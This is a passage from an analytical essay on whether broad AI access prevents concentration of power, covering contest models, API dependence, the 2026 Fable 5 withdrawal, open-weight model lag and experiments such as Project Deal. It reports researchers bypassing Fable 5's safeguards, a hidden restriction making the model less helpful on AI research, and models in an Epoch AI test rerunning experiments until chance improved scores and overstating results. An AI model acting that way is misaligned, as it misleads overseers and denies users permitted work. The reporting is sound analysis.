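Extra power is worth most to players who are closely matched. An army slightly smaller than its enemy gains a great deal by becoming slightly larger, while an army a tenth of its enemy's size gains almost nothing from a few more soldiers. Three nearly equal players therefore all keep building power at about the same rate. If one starts far ahead, the others stop trying to catch up because doing so would take more resources than it is worth. This happens even if the leader has no cost advantage. If two start far ahead of a third, they keep pace with each other and leave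 the third behind.

Papazyan's main result is that equality among powerful players always breaks down in a large enough group. For equality to last, the benefit of a little more power must exceed the cost of maintaining it. With n equal players, that benefit is k(n − 1)/n². If k is 4 and the cost is 0.5, equality can last among six players but not seven. In a large group, each player faces so many equally strong opponents that a little more power hardly improves its chances, so it lets its power run down and equality ends.

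A dictatorship can survive in a group of any size if power has no upper limit and is worth having at all. Each powerless person has a tiny chance of winning, so a larger population puts more pressure on the dictator to stay strong. A small enough oligarchy can also survive however many people it rules.

The same model offers some support for wide access. Lowering the cost of maintaining power lets equality survive in larger groups. If the cost in the example fell from 0.5 to 0.05, equality could last among 78 players instead of six. Cheap AI might have this effect if it helped ordinary people keep up. But a country has far more than 78 people, and each further reduction in cost raises the limit only to another finite number.

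Higher decisiveness also helps equality survive in Papazyan's model, which seems to contradict Hirshleifer. Its players respond to the stakes, so when a small lead matters more, those who are already equal have a stronger reason to keep up with one another. High decisiveness is therefore most dangerous when some people are already behind, as they are with AI.

The main result does not hold when players are very patient. They accept the sacrifices needed to reach the maximum level of power because they expect to benefit from it for a long time, and equality is then the only stable outcome. A society can also stay equal if nobody finds power worth building. And the result applies only to what Papazyan calls "unchecked" competition, in which nobody outside the contest intervenes. He concludes that large societies need to regulate political competition if they want to include everyone.

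### Alliances, law and deterrence

Most large societies do intervene. Competition authorities can block mergers, courts can enforce contracts against rich companies, and constitutions limit what the winner of an election can do with the office. These measures reduce what a contest is worth or stop the winner from using one prize to take the next. None of the models above includes such measures.

The models also largely leave out alliances. If the strongest actor frightens everyone else, they have a reason to combine against it, so it may face more opposition than the second strongest. If the 90 people in the earlier example began to pool their resources once the actor's chance passed a quarter, that chance might never rise much further. But alliances can also favour the strong, since the actor could win the support of ten people by promising them a share of the prize.

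A side that would lose a war may still deter an attack by threatening enough damage that winning wouldn't be worth it. Contest functions don't capture this because they give only each side's chance of winning. Many models, including Hirshleifer's, subtract the effort each side puts in but leave out the damage that fighting does to the prize or to the people involved.

Suppose a stronger side has a 60% chance of winning a prize worth 100, and each side would lose 15 by fighting, whoever wins. The stronger side expects 45 from a fight and the weaker side expects 25. Both would do better to agree on any split that gives the stronger side between 45 and 75. The weaker side might keep more than half of the prize even though it would probably lose a fight. But this protects the weaker side only if it can inflict losses, and an actor with AI good enough to prevent retaliation might have nothing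 to fear.

### Why nobody knows how decisive AI is

Nobody has measured decisiveness for AI. Doing so would require records of many contests that show each rival's AI resources and who won. Researchers would first have to decide what counts as a resource and how to compare different kinds. For example, it isn't obvious whether ten thousand copies of a weak model are more useful than a hundred copies of a strong one, and the answer may be different for writing advertisements than for finding flaws in software.

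Even with good records, the estimate could be misleading. Jia and colleagues identify several problems in estimating contest functions, including endogeneity, which means that rivals decide how much effort to make partly based on their chances of winning. A weak side may fight only when it has some hidden advantage, and a strong side may hold back when it expects an easy victory. Both behaviors would make resources look less important than they are.

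Military history illustrates the difficulty. The political scientist Ivan Arreguín-Toft examined 197 conflicts between unequal sides from 1800 to 1998 and found that the weaker side won nearly a third of them, according to an essay from the Royal Swedish Academy of War Sciences. Weaker sides won more often after 1950. If the stronger side typically had ten times the resources, the overall win rate would imply an m of only about 0.3. But a great power rarely commits all its resources to fighting a distant rebellion, while the rebels may commit all of theirs. Arreguín-Toft attributed the results largely to how the two sides' strategies interacted.

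Hirshleifer cites a study of battles between Allied and German forces in the Second World War, in which extra strength mattered most when the forces were nearly equal, as the difference form predicts. The effect peaked slightly away from exact equality, apparently because German units were more effective. AI contests may not follow the same pattern, since a company competing for customers does not face the same limits as an army.

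A cybersecurity competition could provide a more direct test. Organisers could randomly assign teams different amounts of computing power and record who won. Random assignment would stop teams from choosing their resources according to their chances of winning. Enough rounds would yield an estimate of m for that kind of competition, but elections and wars would need separate estimates.

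## Does using AI through a company's service give people control of it?

Most people who use AI have only API access, which means the model stays on its owner's computers and they reach it through an app or programming interface that the owner can restrict. Contest functions don't account for this dependence because they treat each rival's resources as its own.

### What the user gets and what the owner keeps

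People can do a lot with API access. A small law firm can have a model draft a contract, correct the draft and keep it for good, without buying any specialised chips. The firm decides what to ask and what to do with the answer, but the company that owns the model decides nearly everything else, including the price. According to OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), its flagship model cost $5 per million tokens (short pieces of text) that a customer sent and $30 per million that the model wrote, five times as much as the cheapest model in the series.

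Owners also limit how much people can use a model and what they can use it for. When Anthropic put its model Claude Fable 5 back on sale in July 2026, most subscribers could use up to half their weekly allowance on it for the first week, and then had to use credits. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that smaller AI systems called classifiers check for dangerous cybersecurity requests. Anthropic deliberately set them to block some requests that were probably harmless, and an older model answered those instead.

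An owner can change a model's behaviour without telling its users. At first, Anthropic deliberately made Fable 5 less helpful with some requests about developing frontier models and did not notify users when this happened, although it had mentioned the policy in the technical document published with the model. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reports that the company apologised after an outcry and made the restriction visible, but did not drop it.

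Companies that own AI models can keep records of what users do. Anthropic required 30-day retention of customer data for Fable 5 so it could study attempts to bypass the safeguards. OpenAI may review a user's other conversations if one looks suspicious. Users know much less about the models. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, notes that OpenAI did not disclose the GPT-5.6 models' size, design, training data or training methods.

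Many of these controls exist for good reasons. A company that could not monitor or block anything would struggle to stop a customer from using its model to attack a hospital. But the same controls would let the company favour its friends or hinder its critics, and users have to trust that it won't.

### Use, development, profits and governance

Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023), in *Democratising AI*, distinguish four things that people mean when they talk about democratising AI:

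- **Use:** more people can use AI systems.
- **Development:** more people can help design and build them.
- **Profits:** more people share in the money that AI companies make.
- **Governance:** more people influence decisions about whether, how and by whom AI is used, developed and shared.

A chatbot with a billion users may do very well at giving people access to AI, but badly at giving them a role in its development, a share of its profits or a say in how it is governed. Progress on one of these doesn't guarantee progress on another. More than 1,000 volunteers from around the world built the language model BLOOM, which works in 46 languages. That opened up development, but it gave outsiders no influence over companies' models. A tax on AI companies could spread their profits while leaving their executives in charge.

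The four kinds of AI democratization can also conflict. Few people would benefit directly from using an AI system that discovers drugs, but someone could use it to find new poisons. Seger and colleagues suggest that a few approved users could run such a system and make the resulting medicines available to everyone. If voters chose that arrangement, they would be exercising control over AI by limiting their own access to it.

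Seger and colleagues conclude that governance matters most, because decisions about the other three get their legitimacy from the people they affect. They recommend saying "broad accessibility" instead of "democratisation" when that is all someone means. Even a company that gives its model away may make that decision alone. Emad Mostaque, then head of Stability AI, defended releasing the company's image generator by warning against "a centralised, unelected entity" controlling AI. Seger and colleagues point out that he did not address who should make such a decision.

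### The withdrawals of June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They share an underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. Three days later, Anthropic received a government order barring foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using either model. Fortune (2026) reported that the Commerce Department issued the order using national security export controls. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

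The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and had the model identify software flaws. Anthropic, which was defending its own product, replied that several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws. Customers could hardly judge the dispute for themselves because, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter gave no specific details of its concern.

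The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier that blocked harmless coding requests more often. Customers therefore got back a slightly different product. Anthropic also promised to give the government expanded early access to its most capable future models.

On 26 June, while Fable 5 was still unavailable, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners at the government's request. The administration would approve customers case by case, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns*. The German broadcaster DW reported that officials feared foreign militaries or intelligence services could exploit software flaws that such models found. OpenAI agreed to the limits but did not want the process to become the "long-term default".

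President Trump had signed an executive order on 2 June creating a voluntary system for the government to examine new models. NYU Stern's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* notes that the order says nothing in it authorises mandatory licensing, but Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the system is voluntary "in name only". OpenAI had a reason to agree to the government's request, because it had just seen a competitor lose its best models. That may not be the whole explanation, though. A source told Axios in *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) that OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before Anthropic's withdrawal.

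These events show that API users depend on the provider's government as well as on the provider. They also show that AI companies can be subject to political control, which should reassure people who fear that the companies' owners will have unchecked power. An elected government may restrict access on its citizens' behalf, as Seger and colleagues recognise. But this order was made without a public process, and customers abroad had no vote in electing the government that made it. In *#163 A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, the analyst Bharath Reddy treats the American rules as a problem of AI sovereignty for other countries. Anthropic accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted them to do so through a transparent process set out in law.

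### China's draft rules

On 16 October 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The controls would cover deploying restricted models overseas, but not accessing them through websites, apps or programming interfaces, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). A bank in Jakarta could therefore keep sending questions to a restricted model running in China, but the Chinese developer would need permission to install the model on servers in Indonesia.

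The American order stopped foreigners from using two models. The Chinese draft would let foreigners use restricted models but make it harder for them to hold copies. It exempts technology already made public through open-source releases, which no government could easily take back.

### Who controls the providers?

Customers who buy shares in an AI provider may still have little say in its decisions. Anthropic went public in November 2026 and raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed with US regulators in October, describes a structure with five classes of shares that gives public shareholders little control.

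| Class | Main holders | Voting power |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and founders | At most 49.9% of general shareholder votes |
| F | A company owned by seven co-founders | 50.1% of general shareholder votes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the board |
| N | Business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires it |
| E | Employees | Votes on certain protections |

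Anthropic's Class F is a single share with no claim on the company's profits, and issuing more stock cannot dilute its votes (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). Anthropic warns in the filing that ordinary shareholders' votes will usually not change the result.

The founders' share of the vote far exceeds their financial stake. The seven founders each own about 240 million ordinary shares, together roughly a tenth of the company. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their equity. If they do, they would together own about 2% of the company but still hold 50.1% of the vote.

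None of the seven Anthropic founders controls the share's votes alone. If most of them cannot agree on how to cast those votes, they are split in the same proportions as the Class A holders' votes. The share disappears if fewer than three of the seven remain in their holding company for 90 days. Dina (2026) reports in *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* that the seven do not include Mann, whom Anthropic still considers a co-founder.

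The trust is a separate check. Its trustees choose most of the directors but do not run the company, and their Class T share gives them no financial interest. Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, traces control from the trust and founders, who elect the board, through the board to the executives and staff who decide how to train, price and restrict Claude. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

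This structure might protect safety research from investors who want quick profits. It spreads power over Anthropic among several groups but gives none to the company's hundreds of millions of users.

Founder control is common elsewhere too. Lichtenberg cites figures showing that 41% of companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years. The founders of Google and Meta have long held most of the votes at their companies through special shares. OpenAI is different, because a restructuring in October 2025 gave a nonprofit foundation the power to appoint its board. But paying for the service doesn't give customers a vote at any of these companies.

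The providers also depend on the companies they rent computers from. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports that Anthropic's filing includes $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure.

### What an open-weight model changes

Someone who downloads an open-weight model and runs it on their own computers takes over most of the decisions that an API owner makes.

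| | API access | Own copy of an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Price | The owner sets it | The holder pays for computers and electricity |
| Usage limits | The owner sets them | Only the holder's hardware limits use |
| Permitted uses | The owner can block requests | The law and the licence apply, but the developer can rarely enforce the licence |
| Behaviour | The owner can change it | The holder can retrain the model |
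| Logs | The owner can keep and review them | Logs stay on the holder's computers |
| Updates | The owner decides when they happen | The holder can keep the old version |
| Withdrawal | The owner or its government can end access | Nobody can recall the copies |

The last row shows the clearest difference. In 2023, Meta gave access to the parameters of its language model LLaMA to academic researchers and some others, whom it approved case by case. Seger and colleagues report that someone leaked the parameters a week later and that anyone could then download them. Meta lost the ability to decide who had the model, which Anthropic had with Fable 5.

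People who hold their own copy of a model still depend on others for the means to run it. A large model needs a lot of computing power, so many holders rent computers from a cloud company, which can raise its prices or close their accounts. Those who buy their own chips depend on the few companies that make them and on the governments that control their export. Seger and colleagues note that restricting computing power can limit misuse of powerful models, but the same restrictions could also limit legitimate holders. Holders of small models are less dependent, since some of these models can run on an ordinary home computer.

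Having their own copy of a model protects people from losing access to it, but does less to keep them from falling behind, because they cannot make the developer publish the next version. A town that runs its own copy of a 2026 model can still use it in 2030, but by then its rivals may have something much better. Open-weight models also usually trail the best closed ones.

### When can users switch?

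People can depend on a supplier without being ruled by it. Nearly everyone in a rich country depends on an electricity company, and no electricity company governs a country. One reason is that regulators often limit what these companies charge and require them to serve everyone in their area. Another is that electricity is a simple product, while an AI provider can give some users, such as political opponents, worse advice in ways they may not notice. The comparison is therefore reassuring about AI only if law or competition stops providers from doing this.

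Competition does have some effect. Anthropic changed its policy within two days of Fable 5's release in response to an outcry over the model's hidden restriction. Customers also disliked the 30-day data rule. Mowshowitz lists it among the reasons Anthropic struggled against OpenAI and others in the third quarter of 2026, along with unpopular models and a strong new one from OpenAI. Anthropic's revenue still grew by 45% in three months, so the damage was mild, but a provider has a reason to treat customers well if it expects them to leave otherwise.

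Switching models helps only while a comparable one is available. When Anthropic withdrew Fable 5, its customers could use GPT-5.5 or an older Claude model, but most of them could not use GPT-5.6, because the government had asked OpenAI to limit it too. If decisiveness is high, even a slightly worse substitute may be a serious disadvantage. A trading firm that loses the best model for three weeks might lose most of its contests during that time, even if it still has a good model.

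Switching providers also gets harder the more a company uses a model. A company that has spent two years building its accounts, customer service and software around one model would have to test everything again with another. Providers have an incentive to make switching harder still. In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, the analyst Harrison Rolfes says that Anthropic needs to become so integrated into its customers' businesses that switching would be almost impossible. His advice is about profits, but customers who cannot leave also lose their main way to object to a provider's decisions.

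People cannot leave a service over bias they do not know about. If a model's advice subtly favoured its owner, users might not notice, because each would see only a few answers, and those might not look suspicious individually. Researchers could compare thousands of answers, but the owner might change the model before they finished.

Customers have influence only as long as the provider needs their money. A company that earned more by using its best model itself than by selling access could do without them. Switching to a competitor also doesn't stop a company from using a model that it never put on sale.

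## How far do ordinary users' models trail the strongest, and what does the gap cost them?

People who use the best open-weight model are usually several months behind those who pay for the best closed one. Paying customers may themselves be behind the laboratories' own staff, who can use unreleased models.

### Open-weight and closed models

Researchers usually measure this gap in time, by checking how long ago a closed model first reached the best open-weight model's test score. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) does this with an index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

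This kind of lag grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model comes out, so figures from release days make open-weight models look more up to date than they usually are. Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, was only 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, avoids this problem by averaging the lag over a period. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the open-weight model with the highest score on its index of many tests. It then found the latest date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The average lag was four months. This estimate is lenient because it counts a statistical tie as catching up. If the open-weight model must score higher, the lag is six months.

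The average difference in scores was 8 points. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first models trained to reason at length appeared. At that rate, gaining 8 points takes about seven months, which is closer to the stricter estimate.

Even these figures may be too low. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 tests and finds that open models lag by four to six months on public tests but by eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. Epoch AI suggests that the makers of open-weight models may tune them more aggressively to public tests.

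It isn't clear whether the gap is growing. Epoch AI's earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months, so by that measure the gap has widened slightly. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) suggests that it is narrowing. It compares models by the length of task they can complete, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Open-weight models were about 4.4 months behind, but the length of task they could complete was doubling every 3.9 months, compared with every 5.5 months for closed models.

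It is easy to read too much into trends like this. In *Prediction* (June 2026), Dborin, who founded the AI company Doubleword, drew a line through the lags on Artificial Analysis's main index and found that they would reach zero on 3 December. Dborin did not believe this result, because the average lag across 18 tests had stayed almost flat at just under five months. On that date, Raschka's measurement on a related index still showed a gap of three months.

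Government testers have looked most closely at cybersecurity. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that leading open-weight models trailed the frontier by four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that the Chinese model GLM-5.2 matched closed models four months older on 70 short tasks. In a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as a closed model almost seven months older. AISI had fewer tests of this kind and treats them as weaker evidence, but a longer lag on long tasks would matter because AI replaces the most human work when it can do them.

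CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable in cybersecurity than the strongest closed American models. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind in October. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the gap had "broadly held".

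### Models that laboratories keep to themselves

All these figures compare models that outsiders can test. Epoch AI notes that the leading laboratories sometimes withhold their most capable models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons.

The best-documented example is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. It was the first model that could build sophisticated exploits, programs that take advantage of software flaws, without human help. Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations that defend important software, and they used it to find more than 10,000 flaws. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026) that an open-weight model with similarly strong abilities arrived about five months later. They work for Anthropic and were assessing a competitor's product, but Barry's independent estimate is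 not far from theirs.

The five months run from a model's announcement to its imitation, so they exclude any time the laboratory spent using the model before announcing it. If a company uses a new model for two months before selling it, and open-weight developers take another four months to match it, people with open-weight models are six months behind the company's own staff. Outsiders cannot observe the period before release, so they don't know how long it usually is or whether it is growing. A company has a reason to shorten it if it is racing to win customers, and to lengthen it if it fears misuse or earns more by using the model itself.

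No single laboratory is far ahead in publicly available models. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that in October 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place on Epoch AI's index, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon tied with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. This makes it less likely that one company could dominate the others, but it doesn't help people who have access to none of these models.

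### Who has the computing power?

Computing power limits both how good a model a developer can train and how many copies of it anyone can run. Epoch AI estimates that training the open-weight model DeepSeek-V4-Pro, released in April 2026, took about 10^25 arithmetic operations. It estimates about seven times as many for OpenAI's GPT-5, released eight months earlier, and about fifty times as many for xAI's Grok 4, but calls both of these figures speculative.

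The largest training runs have grown about 4.5-fold a year since 2010, according to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). A developer whose computing power grows more slowly falls further behind every year. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the biggest cloud companies have quadrupled their capital spending since GPT-4 came out in March 2023. These owners are growing fast, but their share of the world's computing power also depends on how much everyone else buys.

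The same newsletter reports that demand for AI output appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce it. If computing power is scarce, its owners can serve themselves before the people who rent it.

People can avoid this dependence by running a smaller model at home, but then they fall further behind. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a finding from August 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics chips match the best models from up to a year earlier.

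### What a weaker model cost in Project Deal

A lag of several months matters only if it makes people worse off. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested this with real belongings. In December 2025, 69 employees in its San Francisco office volunteered to let AI agents, each with $100 to spend, buy and sell for them. Claude interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell, what they might buy, their prices and how their agent should bargain.

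The agents then posted offers, haggled and closed deals on the office messaging system, without consulting anyone. Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's strongest model. In the other two, each agent had a 50% chance of using Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. Only one of the four markets, an all-Opus one, was real, and the participants did not know which until they had answered a survey about all four. In the real market, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total.

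People did better when Opus represented them:

| Outcome | Difference with Opus instead of Haiku | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | 2.07 more | Yes |
| Chance that a listed item sold | About 7 percentage points higher | No, narrowly |
| Price received for the same item | $2.68 higher | Yes |
| Price paid for the same item | $2.45 lower | Yes |
| Satisfaction with a deal, on a 7-point scale | 0.22 points higher | No |

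The weaker model cost its users roughly an eighth of the average item price of $20.05, whether they were buying or selling. Some differences were much larger. The same broken bicycle, with the same buyer and seller, went for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on prices or on the chance of a sale.

People did not seem to notice the disadvantage. They rated the fairness of deals from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides. The average was 4.05 for deals that Opus made and 4.06 for Haiku's. Anthropic concludes that people with weaker models might not realise they are worse off.

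The fairness ratings support this better than another of Anthropic's reported results. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's. That split is consistent with people being unable to tell the difference, but with so few people it is also consistent with a fairly strong preference for Opus. The fairness ratings are limited evidence too, because someone who sells an old lamp for $2 less than they might have got may reasonably still call the deal fair.

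The participants were volunteers from one company who were unusually willing to trust AI. The stakes were low, they were spending money they had been given, and colleagues have reasons to be nice to each other. People bargaining over a house or a salary might watch their agents more closely, but they would also have more to lose. Anthropic notes that the price differences may be overstated if Opus was better at finding good opportunities. Anthropic also sells Opus, the more expensive model, so it benefits from evidence that a better model is worth its higher price.

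Nobody could step in during the bargaining, so the study tested autonomous AI more than AI that assists a person. A person who had to approve each deal might have refused some of the worst ones, but the fairness ratings suggest that many people would have approved them.

Other researchers have found that better models bargain better. Anthropic says its results are similar to those of Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), who studied how a model's size affects its negotiating skill. It also cites Imas, Lee and Misra (2025), who found that people's characteristics and instructions affect how well their agents perform. That is somewhat at odds with Project Deal, where the instructions made little difference. Most recent research of this kind uses imaginary goods or goods from a database, whereas Project Deal used things that people owned.

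The two models in Project Deal, Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, score about 150 and 143 on Epoch AI's index. That 7-point gap is close to today's average gap of 8 between open-weight and closed models, so someone who uses the best open-weight model to bargain against the best closed one might lose a similar amount. This is a rough guide, because the index was not designed to measure bargaining and both scores are uncertain.

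A loss of an eighth is far from domination, but bargaining tends to limit losses, because either side can walk away from a bad offer and a deal usually leaves both better off. The same gap between models could lead to much larger losses in a lawsuit or a race to buy shares, where one side's gain is the other's loss.

### How AI research could widen the gap

A feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research could widen these gaps. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that this could happen quickly, because the world's total research effort grows by less than 5% a year while the work AI can do is growing far faster.

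Suppose one developer is four months ahead of another. If AI doubles the leader's speed and leaves the follower's unchanged, after a year the leader will have made two years' worth of progress at the old pace and the follower one, so the lead will have grown from four months' worth of progress to sixteen. If AI doubles the speed of both and the follower stays four months behind, those four months now contain twice as much progress. The gap in ability can therefore grow even when the lag in months stays the same.

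AI companies already use their models to help build new ones. The Decoder reports that OpenAI had GPT-5.6 Sol run the final stage of training for a smaller model, Luna, on its own from a fairly vague instruction. OpenAI's researchers also produced more than twice as much text per person with Sol, though that doesn't measure how much faster they made discoveries. In June 2026 Anthropic said that Claude could handle the incremental work between major changes of approach. It added that no AI could yet design its own successor without human help, but that this "could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for".

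Epoch AI tested how close AI is to doing such research alone (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). It gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 the task of inventing a training technique that would beat a strong existing method. Each had 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips and no internet access. Epoch AI compared their results with a technique in which an AI learns from its own earlier mistakes. Human researchers had recently published this technique, and neither model had seen it.

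Sol achieved 15% of the human technique's gain, apparently by copying older methods, and Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and their write-ups overstated the results. Researchers would therefore have to check all such work carefully, which reduces the time it saves.

Newer models did better but still did not match the original result, even though the published paper was probably in their training data. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the human technique from memory. Fable 5 fell short even when Epoch AI gave it the paper, so models seem to struggle with carrying out ideas as well as coming up with them.

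The test shows that these models could not replace researchers on a whole project in the autumn of 2026. It is weaker evidence that leads will not widen, because it covered only one technique and laboratories may have stronger models than the ones Epoch AI tested. AI can also speed up human researchers without being able to replace them. Owen and Bye add that progress has been exceptionally fast, and that recent models score far better than models from a year earlier would have.

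### What narrows the gap

Developers who trail the leaders can learn from what the leaders publish. Anyone who read the paper could use the technique in Epoch AI's test, and within months new models had apparently learned it from their training data. Partly because of such advances, the computing power needed to train a model of a given quality falls by roughly two-thirds each year, according to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*.

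Developers that are behind can also imitate a stronger model through distillation, which means training a new model on the stronger one's answers. They can collect those answers as ordinary paying customers, so it is hard for a company to sell a model widely without helping its rivals copy it.

Latecomers can save a great deal of computing power in these ways. Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from January 2026, scores about the same on Epoch AI's index as Grok 4, which was six months older. Epoch AI estimates that training Kimi K2.5 took little more than a hundredth as much computing power, though its figure for Grok 4 is speculative. But latecomers cannot read research that a laboratory keeps secret, or collect answers from a model that it never sells.

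Falling prices help ordinary users more directly. In AISI's cybersecurity tests, on tasks that both models solved every time, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task at list prices and DeepSeek-V4-Pro cost $0.28. A user could run DeepSeek-V4-Pro more than forty times for the price of one attempt with Claude Opus 4.5. The extra attempts might make up for some difference in quality when it is easy to check which attempt succeeded, as with a program that either runs or crashes.

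For much everyday work, a slightly weaker model is good enough. Mozilla found that slightly weaker models and the strongest ones could both do tasks that take a person less than eight hours. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that the open-weight models GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow so quickly.

The gap between models matters more when people use them against each other. A tenant who uses AI to check whether a lease is legal isn't harmed by the landlord having a better model, as long as the answer is right. But if AI agents negotiate the rent for both sides, the landlord's better model could cost the tenant money every month.

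## Do people with the same tools gain equally from them?

The argument that wide access to AI prevents the concentration of power depends on people being able to use AI about equally well. Early experiments were even more encouraging, suggesting that AI helps the weakest performers most.

### Early experiments on narrow tasks

*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) reviews several experiments published in 2023 in which workers used AI to answer customers' questions or to write press releases, advertisements and consulting memos. AI improved average performance by up to about 0.4 standard deviations, enough to move a worker from the 50th percentile to about the 66th. The people who had performed worst beforehand gained the most.

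The tasks were narrow, and workers could often use the AI's output with little change. If a chatbot drafts a good press release, a poor writer and an excellent one can hand in almost the same text. The tool improves the poor writer's work more, so the gap between them shrinks.

### The experiment in Kenya

Otis and colleagues studied a much broader task, running a small business. They recruited 640 business owners in Kenya through Facebook ads. The median owner was 26, had a college degree and had been in business for a year. Most made between $15 and $340 a month in profit, from businesses such as poultry farms, food stalls and internet cafés.

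The researchers randomly chose 322 owners to receive free use of an assistant on WhatsApp built on OpenAI's GPT-4. It answered each question with three to five suggestions. The other 318 received links to business guides, which almost nobody seems to have used. Owners reported their revenue and profits in three surveys before the experiment and four during the two months after it began.

On average, the assistant made no statistically significant difference. But the version published in *Management Science*, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports opposite effects on two halves of the sample. Owners whose businesses had been performing below the median did nearly 10% worse because of the assistant, while those above it may have gained over 15%.

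The evidence is stronger for the loss than for the gain. Researchers usually call a result significant if the chance of seeing one so large would be less than 5% when the true effect is zero. After correcting for testing several effects at once, Otis and colleagues put this chance at 2% for the loss and 9% for the gain. It was also 2% for the difference between the two groups.

### Why judgement matters

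The weaker and stronger owners asked similar questions and got similar advice. The weaker owners sent an average of 18.6 messages and the stronger ones 15.5, and both groups received roughly two dozen suggestions per person. A program trained to guess an owner's group from their questions did no better than chance.

Weaker owners tended to follow the assistant's generic advice, such as cutting prices or buying advertisements, which can lose money if few new customers come. In surveys, 39% of weaker owners without the assistant mentioned discounts or advertising, and having the assistant raised this share by about 12 percentage points. Stronger owners looked for suggestions that suited their business. *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, describes an internet café that began renting out gaming accessories and a car wash that introduced a popular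 detergent and sold cold drinks to waiting customers.

The same advice could help one business owner and hurt another. Suppose half of an assistant's suggestions would raise profits by 6% and half would lower them by 6%. An owner who picks a good one three times out of four gains an average of 3% per suggestion followed, while an owner who picks a good one only one time in three loses an average of 2%. Following more suggestions increases both the gain and the loss. People may do worse than chance, as the second owner does, if the bad suggestions are also the easiest to carry out. For example, an owner may cut prices because that is easier than finding a better detergent.

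This explanation is plausible, but the researchers arrived at it by exploring the data after the experiment. In a February 2024 draft, Otis and colleagues had instead attributed the losses to weaker owners asking for help with harder tasks. Money may also have contributed, because the stronger businesses were by definition those with higher revenue and profits, so their owners could more easily afford new stock or a backup power supply.

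GPT-4 is also far behind today's models, which may give fewer bad suggestions or ask more about an owner's circumstances before advising. David Holtz, one of the researchers, told Columbia Business School that people need expertise "as a complement to AI access". He also said the assistant needed only a few small changes to help nearly everyone. Some evidence suggests that human coaches can help people use AI advice well.

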